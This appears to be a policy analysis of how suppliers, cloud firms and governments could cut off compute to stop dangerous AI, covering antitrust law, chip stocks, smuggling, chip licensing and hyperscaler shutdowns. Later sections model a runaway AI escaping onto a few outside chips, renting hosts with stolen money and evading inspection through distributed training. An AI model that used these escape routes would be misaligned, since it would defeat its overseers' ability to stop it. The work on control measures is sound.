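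A cloud provider's refusal to serve an AI company on safety grounds is more believable when it hurts the provider. If Google stopped serving OpenAI and said that OpenAI's latest model was dangerous, many people would suspect that it wanted to harm a competitor. The same warning from Microsoft would carry more weight with other cloud providers, because Microsoft would be sacrificing its own investment in OpenAI. However, the companies with the most believable warnings also have the most reason to keep quiet.

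### Competition law

Even companies that wanted to join a cut-off might worry about breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons.

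Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts might treat a joint pause in AI development as per se illegal, because competitors would be agreeing to limit output. The companies also could not count on a safety defense under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

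Felstead discusses developers that pause their own work. Suppliers that agreed not to serve a developer would be taking part in a group boycott, and US courts have treated some boycotts as illegal per se too. A boycott could look worse than a pause because some of the suppliers compete with the developer they would be refusing to serve.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that stops on its own faces much less risk under it. ASML could act without a pact, although a monopolist that refuses to sell can face separate claims that it has abused its position. Cloud companies would need an agreement, and to trust each other they would want firm commitments, notice of each other's decisions, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead notes that those features would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. The legal obstacle is therefore greatest for cloud companies, whose coalition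 is already the hardest to assemble.

To get around this, each company could sign a separate contract with the same independent auditor, whose test results would trigger a pause. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would restrict what another could sell.

Four AI developers have already been sued over a much looser arrangement than a joint cut-off. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the former xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. The subscribers object only to the alleged agreement, not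 to a company slowing down by itself.

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. The episode supports Olson in one respect, since four rivals endorsed a common position within a day, but it also gave their lawyers a reason to advise against public statements next time.

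AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

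For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a quick written opinion on a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

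The agencies could provide that guidance in their new guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and were working on an update this summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Congress could also amend the statute that protects joint research from triple damages. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the statute currently excludes agreements to restrict output.

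Some of the fear of antitrust law may be exaggerated. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An executive who saw a dangerous system spreading through the company's servers would probably shut it down first and deal with lawsuits afterwards. The law is more likely to discourage the meetings, shared procedures and advance promises that would let several companies act within hours.

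Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires companies to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. This would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, but it would also give the decision to the government.

### The governments behind the companies

Political scientists have a theory of how governments use companies in this way. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that global business networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Banks, for example, wanted a quick and secure way to send each other payment instructions, and the messaging service SWIFT became more useful as more of them joined. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions used it. A government with authority over such a hub can use it against others, even though nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of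 Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more generally as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, it needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using that authority. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

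Farrell and Newman's theory applies well to chip production, because each of the few companies involved has a home government that can stop its exports or close its plants. It applies poorly to small owners of accelerators, because the thousands of places that could host a few chips resemble an ordinary market with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, which Farrell and Newman exclude.

Six governments have jurisdiction over the main suppliers: the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany. Japan is included because its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. The table compares the companies that would have to refuse at each stage with the governments that could order them to.

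| Stage | Companies that must refuse | Their home governments |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, or Zeiss, or Trumpf | Netherlands or Germany |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC at first; later Samsung and Intel too | Taiwan at first; later South Korea and the United States too |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Data centers | Every owner with enough chips for the purpose | United States for at least 78% of computing power (end of 2025); many others for the rest |

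Government involvement reduces the number of parties most at the data center stage. All five hyperscalers are American, as are CoreWeave and xAI, so one order from the US government could replace seven corporate decisions. In the earlier example, replacing five separate decisions, each with a 0.8 chance of refusal, with a single one would raise the probability of a joint refusal from 0.33 to 0.8, assuming the companies obeyed. An order would also remove the temptation to profit from a rival's refusal, and a government has more reason than a company to care about harm to everyone else.

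However, a government can also prevent companies from refusing to supply. It could order them to continue, or leave the threat of antitrust suits in place. The American government looks like a doubtful leader for a coalition at present, given its reaction to the companies' request for an exemption. But its cooperation would matter most because American companies own most of the chips. Those companies would also bear most of the cost of a shutdown, much as Olson expected of the largest member of a group.

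Legal powers may be another weak point. Governments routinely use export controls to block sales abroad, but they have far less experience ordering companies to switch off paying customers at home. Farrell and Newman found a similar gap in their study of the internet, where the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. Their theory also describes governments putting pressure on foreigners, whereas in a shutdown the United States would have to put pressure on some of its own most valuable companies.

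Governments, rather than companies, would probably have to agree on a halt in chip production. The halt would have to last for years, and a company would be unlikely to hold out that long alone against its shareholders and its own government. In an emergency inside a data center, however, the owner can cut the power before any official has read a report about it. The cloud companies would have to make that decision themselves, unless governments had given them orders in advance.

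## If new chips stopped, how long would existing and stockpiled chips last?

If chip makers refused to supply new chips, a data center would keep running on the chips it already had. Its owner would notice only when an order failed to arrive or a broken chip couldn't be replaced, which could take weeks or years depending on which suppliers refused.

### Delays at each stage

If a supplier refuses to continue at one stage of production, chips already past that stage will still arrive, over roughly the time the remaining steps take. A leading-edge wafer typically spends three to four months in the fab, and packaging and testing add some weeks. Server makers then build the machines, and data center operators install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks, according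 to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Refusal | Main suppliers | Time until fewer new chips start running |
|---|---|---|
| ASML stops selling EUV machines | One | Probably two years or more |
| ASML stops servicing machines it has sold | One | Perhaps one to two years |
| TSMC stops starting wafers | One, with two small rivals | Five to nine months |
| TSMC stops packaging | One, with several small rivals | One to four months |
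| Server makers stop deliveries | Many | Weeks to three months |

Ending EUV sales would take effect slowly because TSMC could give AI more of its existing capacity. The big American designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so by outbidding phone makers they could have had eight times as many without any new machines. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that pace it would take a little over two years to grow eightfold. Growth in 2026 has already used up part of that increase. Memory might run short sooner, since AI already uses nearly all HBM and HBM makers use EUV machines too, but they could convert some of their ordinary memory lines.

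ASML could act faster by refusing to maintain machines it has already delivered, which need regular adjustment and spare parts. The best evidence concerns deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that ASML still sells to China. The Dutch government reportedly planned to let ASML's licenses to service the most advanced of them expire (Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the machines might stop working the following year. That forecast still seems untested, because in August 2026 Washington was considering pressing the Dutch to end such servicing (TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026)). TSMC might keep its machines running longer than a Chinese fab could, because it has its own engineers and stores of parts.

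How quickly a stop at one stage of production takes effect depends on how much work remains between that stage and the data center. Stops at the most concentrated stages tend to take effect most slowly because those stages happen to be furthest from the data center, not because they are concentrated. TSMC dominates wafers and packaging to about the same degree, yet a packaging stop would take effect months earlier. For a coalition that needs to act quickly, packaging offers the best combination of few suppliers and a short delay, at most a few months.

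When production stopped, many chips already sold would not yet be running. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation lags sales by three months, and only 12 million if it lags by six. If production had stopped completely on that date, the amount of AI computing in operation could still have grown by a quarter to two-thirds before leveling off.

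### How much computing would remain

Suppose a halt begins with a stock S₀, and a fraction d of what remains fails each year. After n years the stock is

Sₙ = S₀ × (1 − d)ⁿ

A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would shrink to 15.5 million after five years (20 × 0.95⁵) at a loss rate of 5 percent a year, and to 11.8 million at 10 percent. Losing half the stock would take more than 13 years at the lower rate and between six and seven years at the higher one.

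The stock is much larger now. Designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly shipments have since grown 2.5-fold a year, 2026 will add about 33 million, bringing the total to 53 million. That fits a November 2026 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

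| Start of halt | Stock at the start (H100-equivalents) | Five years later, losing 5% a year | Five years later, losing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 15.5 million | 11.8 million |
| End of 2026 | about 53 million | 41 million | 31 million |
| End of 2027, if growth continues | about 135 million | 105 million | 80 million |

The date of the halt affects how much computing remains far more than the failure rate does. Even at a 10 percent loss rate, a halt today would leave the world with more AI computing in five years than it had a year ago. After a 2025 halt, the stocks remaining under the two loss rates differ by 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about what the industry now ships in a month.

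Most of a halt's effect would come from preventing growth in the stock of chips. If shipments merely stayed at their late-2026 level, the total would pass 230 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, which is 15 to 20 times what a halt at the end of 2025 would have left by then. Five years of 2.6-fold annual growth from the end of 2025 would produce about 2.4 billion. Growth that fast is hard to believe, since Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers is already nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

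A leading developer could keep growing for a while after a production halt by taking over chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of running AI computing at the end of 2025, and both were roughly quadrupling their use each year. They could keep up that pace for at most 14 to 16 months after a halt, and only by taking over everyone else's chips. Some of this is happening even without a halt. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI.

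A halt in chip production would barely affect a runaway system that needed 16 chips. At an annual loss rate of 10 percent, the system would lose one or two chips a year, and with 16 spares it could run for more than six years.

### Real failure rates

Meta's failure rate of 9 percent of chips per year supports the upper end of the assumed range, but the rate of permanent loss must be lower. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that Meta found this rate when it trained its Llama model. According to Compute Law Blog, Meta recorded 148 GPU faults and 72 GPU memory faults in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, which is 1.3 percent of the chips, or about 9 percent a year. Meta was counting interruptions to a training run, and a restart or a new cable can fix some of those. Nobody seems to have published the rate of permanent loss.

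At the other extreme, the blogger Sean Goedecke cites an anonymous forum comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 percent a year. Applying the two figures to the stock at the end of 2025 would leave between 12.5 and 16.6 million H100-equivalents after five years, so the assumed rates of 5 and 10 percent look about right.

Chip owners and sellers say that chips last a long time. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use (Fortune, 2025), and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the same of six-year-old GPUs (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). All three companies benefit if investors believe that chips last. The fact that some chips still run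 after eight years also doesn't show how many others of the same age have failed.

Others expect much shorter lives. Shilov reports in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that an unnamed Google architect put the life of a heavily used data center GPU at one to three years. The investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University expect two or three years. Epoch AI uses a range of three to six years for Nvidia's chips.

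If chips wear out at a certain age, losses won't follow the formula above. AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and will grow almost as fast in 2026, so nearly nine-tenths of today's stock is less than two years old. If production stopped now and chips lasted six years, few would fail until 2031, and then most of the stock would fail within two years. If they lasted three years, almost none would be left by the end of 2029. I find it hard to reconcile the three-year figure with Amazon's A100s, but most of the stock is newer hardware that runs hotter and has no long track record.

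### Old chips without new competition

Owners usually retire chips before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work can earn. Newer chips make this happen sooner because they do more work with the same power, and many data centers cannot get more power. According to specifications in Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 has about 30 percent of an H100's computing speed and does 55 percent as much work per watt.

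A halt would remove this pressure. With no better chips to buy, owners would keep old ones as long as they worked, run them more gently and strip dead servers for parts. Retirement ages and resale prices from a booming market are therefore poor guides to how long chips would last in a shortage. Chips now lose 85 to 90 percent of their value within three to four years, according to an analyst quoted by Gulf News, largely because faster ones have come out.

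Older chips add little to the total. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s (the version for China) in 2022 and 2023, equivalent to only 320,000 H100s. In principle, they could match three training clusters of 100,000 H100s each, but each cluster would need more than 300,000 old chips and nearly twice the power. The old chips may also be worse at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, since Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

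Memory matters as much as speed for running a single model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can store the terabyte of weights in a leading open model. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, measured by speed, which would allow about 50 A100s. The larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100, so 50 of them could hold a model four times as big as that open model.

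### More from the same chips

Better algorithms could make up for broken chips many times over. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a stock of chips that shrank by 10 percent a year would become 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as useful for reaching that level each year. This matches the recent growth in hardware, so a halt in chip production would slow progress to roughly the pace that hardware growth alone would give, but would not stop it.

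Progress might slow, however, if researchers had no bigger clusters to test their ideas on. Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Models that can do AI research would make this harder, because they could keep improving algorithms on existing chips.

The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so costs would fall less for someone limited to old chips.

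### Stored, smuggled and hidden chips

Chips age little in storage, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile them before it began. That risk is a reason not to announce a halt long in advance.

Stockpiled parts are less useful than finished chips. Chinese fabs can probably make logic dies faster than Chinese companies can obtain HBM to go with them. If so, stockpiled HBM could go straight into accelerators, but spare dies would add nothing until more memory arrived. The dies would become useful if CXMT, China's largest memory maker, learned to produce HBM in quantity.

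China also holds finished Nvidia accelerators that were smuggled in. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Its evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

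The newest estimate is higher. In *No Red Flags*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts of data centers. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about twice as many if the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' own power draw.

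Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The category includes ordinary servers, but the average price of those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, suggests that they are AI servers. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller gap, about $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 for Malaysia alone.

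ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the total AI computing available to China, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a coalition could cut off. The coalition could not cut off smuggled chips without China's help, and although these are only a few percent of the world's stock, they are enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips.

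Finding hidden chips gets harder as the clusters get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten work through what a satellite could see:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building.
- With 1,000, it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.
- With 100, everything fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

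One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more. An owner trying to hide a data center might avoid detection, perhaps even with 100,000 chips. Public mapping is improving quickly, at least for large sites. They cite an Epoch AI map that covered 15 percent of the world's AI chips, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent.

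Better algorithms, however, reduce the number of chips a training run needs. If a run needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls 3-fold a year, the same run will fit into a 10,000-chip site in about two years. If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, that would happen in seven months.

This is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail before controls on new ones do. An inspector at a packaging plant knows where the chips are and can count them as they leave, which works even if a dangerous model needs only a few. A secret fab would also be much bigger than a secret data center, and so harder to hide. If inspectors tracked all new production, nobody could add to the hidden chips, so the search for them would be finite.

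Barnett thinks that once chips have spread widely, governments may never be able to gather them up again. Among his reasons are that smuggled chips leave no sales records to follow and that armies may refuse to let inspectors into their data centers. A country that has found all its chips must also convince its rivals that it has.

### Reaching equipment after delivery

Suppliers would have much more power if they could switch off what they had already sold. ASML apparently can, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines as a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Disabling them would shorten ASML's delay from years to five to nine months, the time a halt in wafer production takes to affect data centers. It would also halt production of phone and computer chips, and it would not affect accelerators already in use.

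CNAS proposed an operating license for accelerators in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A chip would work only while it held a valid license, which the maker or a regulator would sign with a secret key and renew periodically. To shut chips down, the issuer would stop renewing their licenses. With three-month licenses and staggered renewal dates, half the chips would stop within six weeks and the rest within three months. Nvidia could then shut down models that are already running almost as quickly as it could stop filling new orders.

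A location check is a milder measure. The chip responds to a signed message from a server at a known place, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. By itself, this would only expose smuggled chips. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to work only if their location can be verified, which would combine the check with an off-switch.

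Nvidia objects to built-in off-switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile governments would find a way to use them, that one flaw could disable important systems everywhere, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them, but the security concern is reasonable. A license that expires unless renewed would partly address it, since the chip would not have to accept outside commands. An attacker could still steal the signing key and keep forbidden chips running, or block renewals and shut down hospitals along with AI labs.

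The technology is not ready either. Axios reports that versions of licensing exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against skilled attackers. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated location tracking and other controls built into chips as low in readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes existed. They gave their highest readiness rating to tracking shipments and to closing fabs in a way that rivals can verify.

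Licenses would also come too late for chips already sold. Makers could add them through a software update, but an owner who wanted to escape control would not install it. If every accelerator sold from January 2027 needed a license and the total stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, unlicensed chips would fall to about 38 percent of all AI computing capacity by the end of 2027 and 15 percent a year later. They would still amount to close to 50 million H100-equivalents.

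## How much running AI could the largest data center owners switch off?

For accelerators without a built-in license, someone has to stop the software, lock out the customer or cut the power. The five hyperscalers could do this for a large part of the installed stock. They owned 71 percent of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so if all five had shut down everything they owned, the residual compute would have been

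20 million × (1 − 0.71) = 5.8 million

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025. If the hyperscalers had switched off all of theirs, the remaining capacity would therefore have nearly matched the world total from a year earlier, including the hyperscalers' share.

| Owners who shut down | Share covered | Left over, end of 2025 | Left over now, if shares are unchanged |
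|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone | about 25% | 15 million | 40 million |
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 5.8 million | 15 million |
| The five, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI | 78% | 4.4 million | 12 million |
| Those seven and all Chinese companies | 83% | 3.4 million | 9 million |

The last column uses a current total of about 53 million H100-equivalents, which may be too low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 of the largest sites, some of them unfinished, accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's computing. This implies a world total of about 44 million that month. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing left outside the coalition grows just as fast unless the coalition's share rises.

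A coalition that wants to leave less than some amount T out of a total stock S has to cover a share of at least

1 − T/S

At the end of 2025, a shutdown would have had to cover 99.5 percent of the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents to leave less than one training cluster of 100,000. Even with all five hyperscalers taking part, the organizers would have had to win over the owners of 98 percent of the remaining capacity, including dozens of small cloud companies, laboratories and businesses with their own servers. With today's stock, the shutdown would need to cover 99.8 percent.

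### Training on the leftovers

The 99.5 percent figure is calculated as if someone could pool the leftover chips, which would be very hard. In a training run, each chip works on part of the data, and the chips must keep combining their results into one set of weights. Inside one building they do this over short, very fast cables, but between cities they would need long-distance lines. Sending a terabyte, roughly the size of a leading open model, takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A run that needed 10,000 such exchanges would need more than 90 days just to move the data.

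Distributed training reduces the wait by letting each cluster work alone for longer. If the clusters exchanged results every 500 steps instead of every step, the same run would need 20 exchanges and lose less than five hours, although the model might learn less from each step. Barnett considers this one of the main ways to build a dangerous model on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled adversary might disguise the transfers.

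The sizes of individual clusters show how many a holdout would have to combine for a large run. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists CoreWeave's largest cluster of H100-generation chips at 42,000, and one at Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, at 24,000. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536, Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448. The four largest total just over 100,000, so two American companies and public computing centers in Germany and Switzerland would have to work together to do a single 100,000-chip run on these machines. But clusters of newer chips are larger, and CoreWeave's whole fleet was equivalent to about 850,000 H100s.

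A coalition trying to halt the training of stronger systems should therefore count large sites rather than chips. The sites in Liang's article average a little under 200,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI finds that no single site had 100,000 until Colossus 1 in Memphis reached that size in September 2024, and that the size of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI have each held the record at some point.

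The five hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave could probably prevent most very large runs for a while, but not all of them. China has three of the 60 largest sites. A coalition of American companies could not switch off Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000.

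### Running one copy

A runaway system needs far fewer than 100,000 chips. If a copy takes 16, the 5.8 million chips outside the hyperscalers' control could hold about 360,000 copies. Even if the coalition controlled 99.5 percent of the world's chips, the rest could hold 6,250. To leave too few chips for one copy, it would have to control 99.9999 percent, and no plausible register of chips would be that complete. The remaining chips are also becoming more useful to a runaway system. The growth rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that the average H100-equivalent can now do about 1.8 times as much agent work as it could a year ago.

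If a system spread its copies at random, in proportion to computing power, the chance that all n copies were on hyperscalers' machines would be 0.71ⁿ, or 18 percent for five copies and 3 percent for ten. Even if the coalition covered 99.5 percent of computing power, the chance of catching every copy would drop to one half at about 140 copies. A system trying to survive would have better odds than under random placement, because it would choose hosts outside the coalition.

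Hosting is also affordable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a market rent of $6.53 an hour for an Nvidia H200, an H100 with more memory, so sixteen would cost about $2,500 a day. An agent with stolen money or a paying accomplice could afford that for a long time, although rents would rise sharply once the hyperscalers had shut down.

The coalition could still do the system a great deal of damage. If the system had been running on a million chips and escaped onto 16, it would have lost nearly all of its capacity to work on many things at once. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A few surviving copies might belong in either group, depending on how capable they are and how quickly they can get more chips. In the paper's framework, the impossible cases call for investing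 beforehand in making society harder to attack.

The hyperscalers' 71 percent share is most useful for stopping a runaway system while it still depends on a large cluster, or before any copy has left their data centers. After that, stopping it depends more on where each copy is than on any company's market share.

### Who can stop a job, a customer or a site

Ownership figures also do not show a practical problem. The company that owns a chip may not run it, may not know what it is computing and may not own the building it is in. Four roles matter, and one company can fill several of them.

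| Role | Example | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant: rents computing and runs software on it | Anthropic at Colossus 1 | Its own jobs, one at a time |
| Operator: runs the servers and customer accounts | Google's cloud business | A customer, with all of its jobs |
| Chip owner: holds title to the accelerators | SpaceXAI at Colossus 1 | A lease; the machines too, if it also operates them |
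| Building landlord: supplies space, power and cooling | A colocation company | A room or a whole site |

When Google trains a model in its own data center, it is the customer, cloud provider, chip owner and landlord. At ChronoScale, a small cloud business, these roles are split among several companies. State of AI lists it with 6,144 H100s that it leases from a finance company and keeps in other firms' buildings in Colorado, Minnesota and Utah. To stop one dangerous job there, an official might have to call the customer, ChronoScale, the landlord and perhaps the leasing company before finding someone willing and able to act.

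The tenant can act most precisely because it knows what each job is. An operator can always close a customer's account, but it may see only that the customer's machines are busy. A landlord can cut power to a rack without knowing what software it runs, but this may also cut off unrelated customers.

A tenant cannot by itself switch off copies of its model that another company runs. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models on their own servers. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's share of this work might add about 25 percent, and at most 50 percent, to OpenAI's computing total, and notes that OpenAI does not have operational control over it. If OpenAI decided that one of its released models was dangerous, it would need Microsoft and Amazon to withdraw the model too.

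Microsoft rents some of its computing from smaller clouds and resells it to its own customers, while Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. A developer turned away by a hyperscaler might therefore still use its machines through a reseller. To prevent this, resellers would have to be bound by the refusal too, and each would have to check who its customers were.

Some AI developers have also become suppliers of computing power. SpaceXAI rents chips to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it in building models, and Parekh reports that either side can end these contracts with 90 days' notice. That would be far too slow in an emergency, but the owner could physically switch off the machines at once and settle any contract dispute later. Ending a lease also doesn't take chips out of use. Anthropic is giving up about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceXAI is already offering them to new tenants for early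 2027 at about $5 an hour each.

Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger of the dozens of small AI clouds, according to Epoch AI, and any of them could host a runaway system.

### American operators and national computing programs

An American company may be able to switch off a data center in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public survey of data center projects outside the United States. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them. They asked the search tool Perplexity the same question about each country, then used ordinary searches where it found nothing. Every entry was then checked by hand. The survey records who paid for, built and operated each project, among other details.

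Few projects publish how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough measure of computing power. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the $360 billion in existing and planned investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the total investment, and those operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11 percent.

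Nobody could identify an operator for another 36 percent of the value. The American share could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of those operators were American, to 84 percent, if all of them were. Excluding the projects with unidentified operators, the American share is 75 percent, and it is also 75 percent for AI projects when calculated the same way.

These shares are uncertain for other reasons too. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom, and some governments report little about their computing. Investment pays for land and buildings as well as chips. The review's definition of an operator is also broad. It includes Equinix, an American company that mainly rents out space and power, so some of the 48 percent probably consists of sites where the American company is only a landlord.

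Richardson and colleagues call an American operator a "jurisdictional hook". Under international law, a state may regulate its own companies abroad as well as what happens on its territory. The US government could therefore order an American cloud company to close a customer's account in Frankfurt or Mumbai, but the host government might order the company to keep it open. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim is different from control, which depends on who can enforce an order and whether the company cooperates. The American and Chinese laws they cite compel companies to hand over data held abroad, which is a much smaller demand than switching off servers.

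National computing programs, or "sovereign AI" projects, made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, companies appear to own most of them. If a government has an American cloud company run its new national data center, the coalition may not need a new member to switch it off, because the company can lock out users even though the building is on the government's soil.

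Nearly all the supercomputers in the review belonged to governments or public-private partnerships. No American cloud company could log in and shut down a publicly run machine such as JUPITER or Isambard-AI, so a coalition that wanted either one off would need to ask the institution that runs it or its government. Each of these machines has far fewer than 100,000 chips, so individually they matter little for a halt to training, but each adds another owner to contact in a search for one runaway copy.

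### A ladder of responses in the United States

Even in the United States, where most of the large sites are, nobody can count on cutting the power quickly. The Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues sorts the possible responses into six levels, each costlier and less precise than the last.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer or the firm deploying it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody looks closely |
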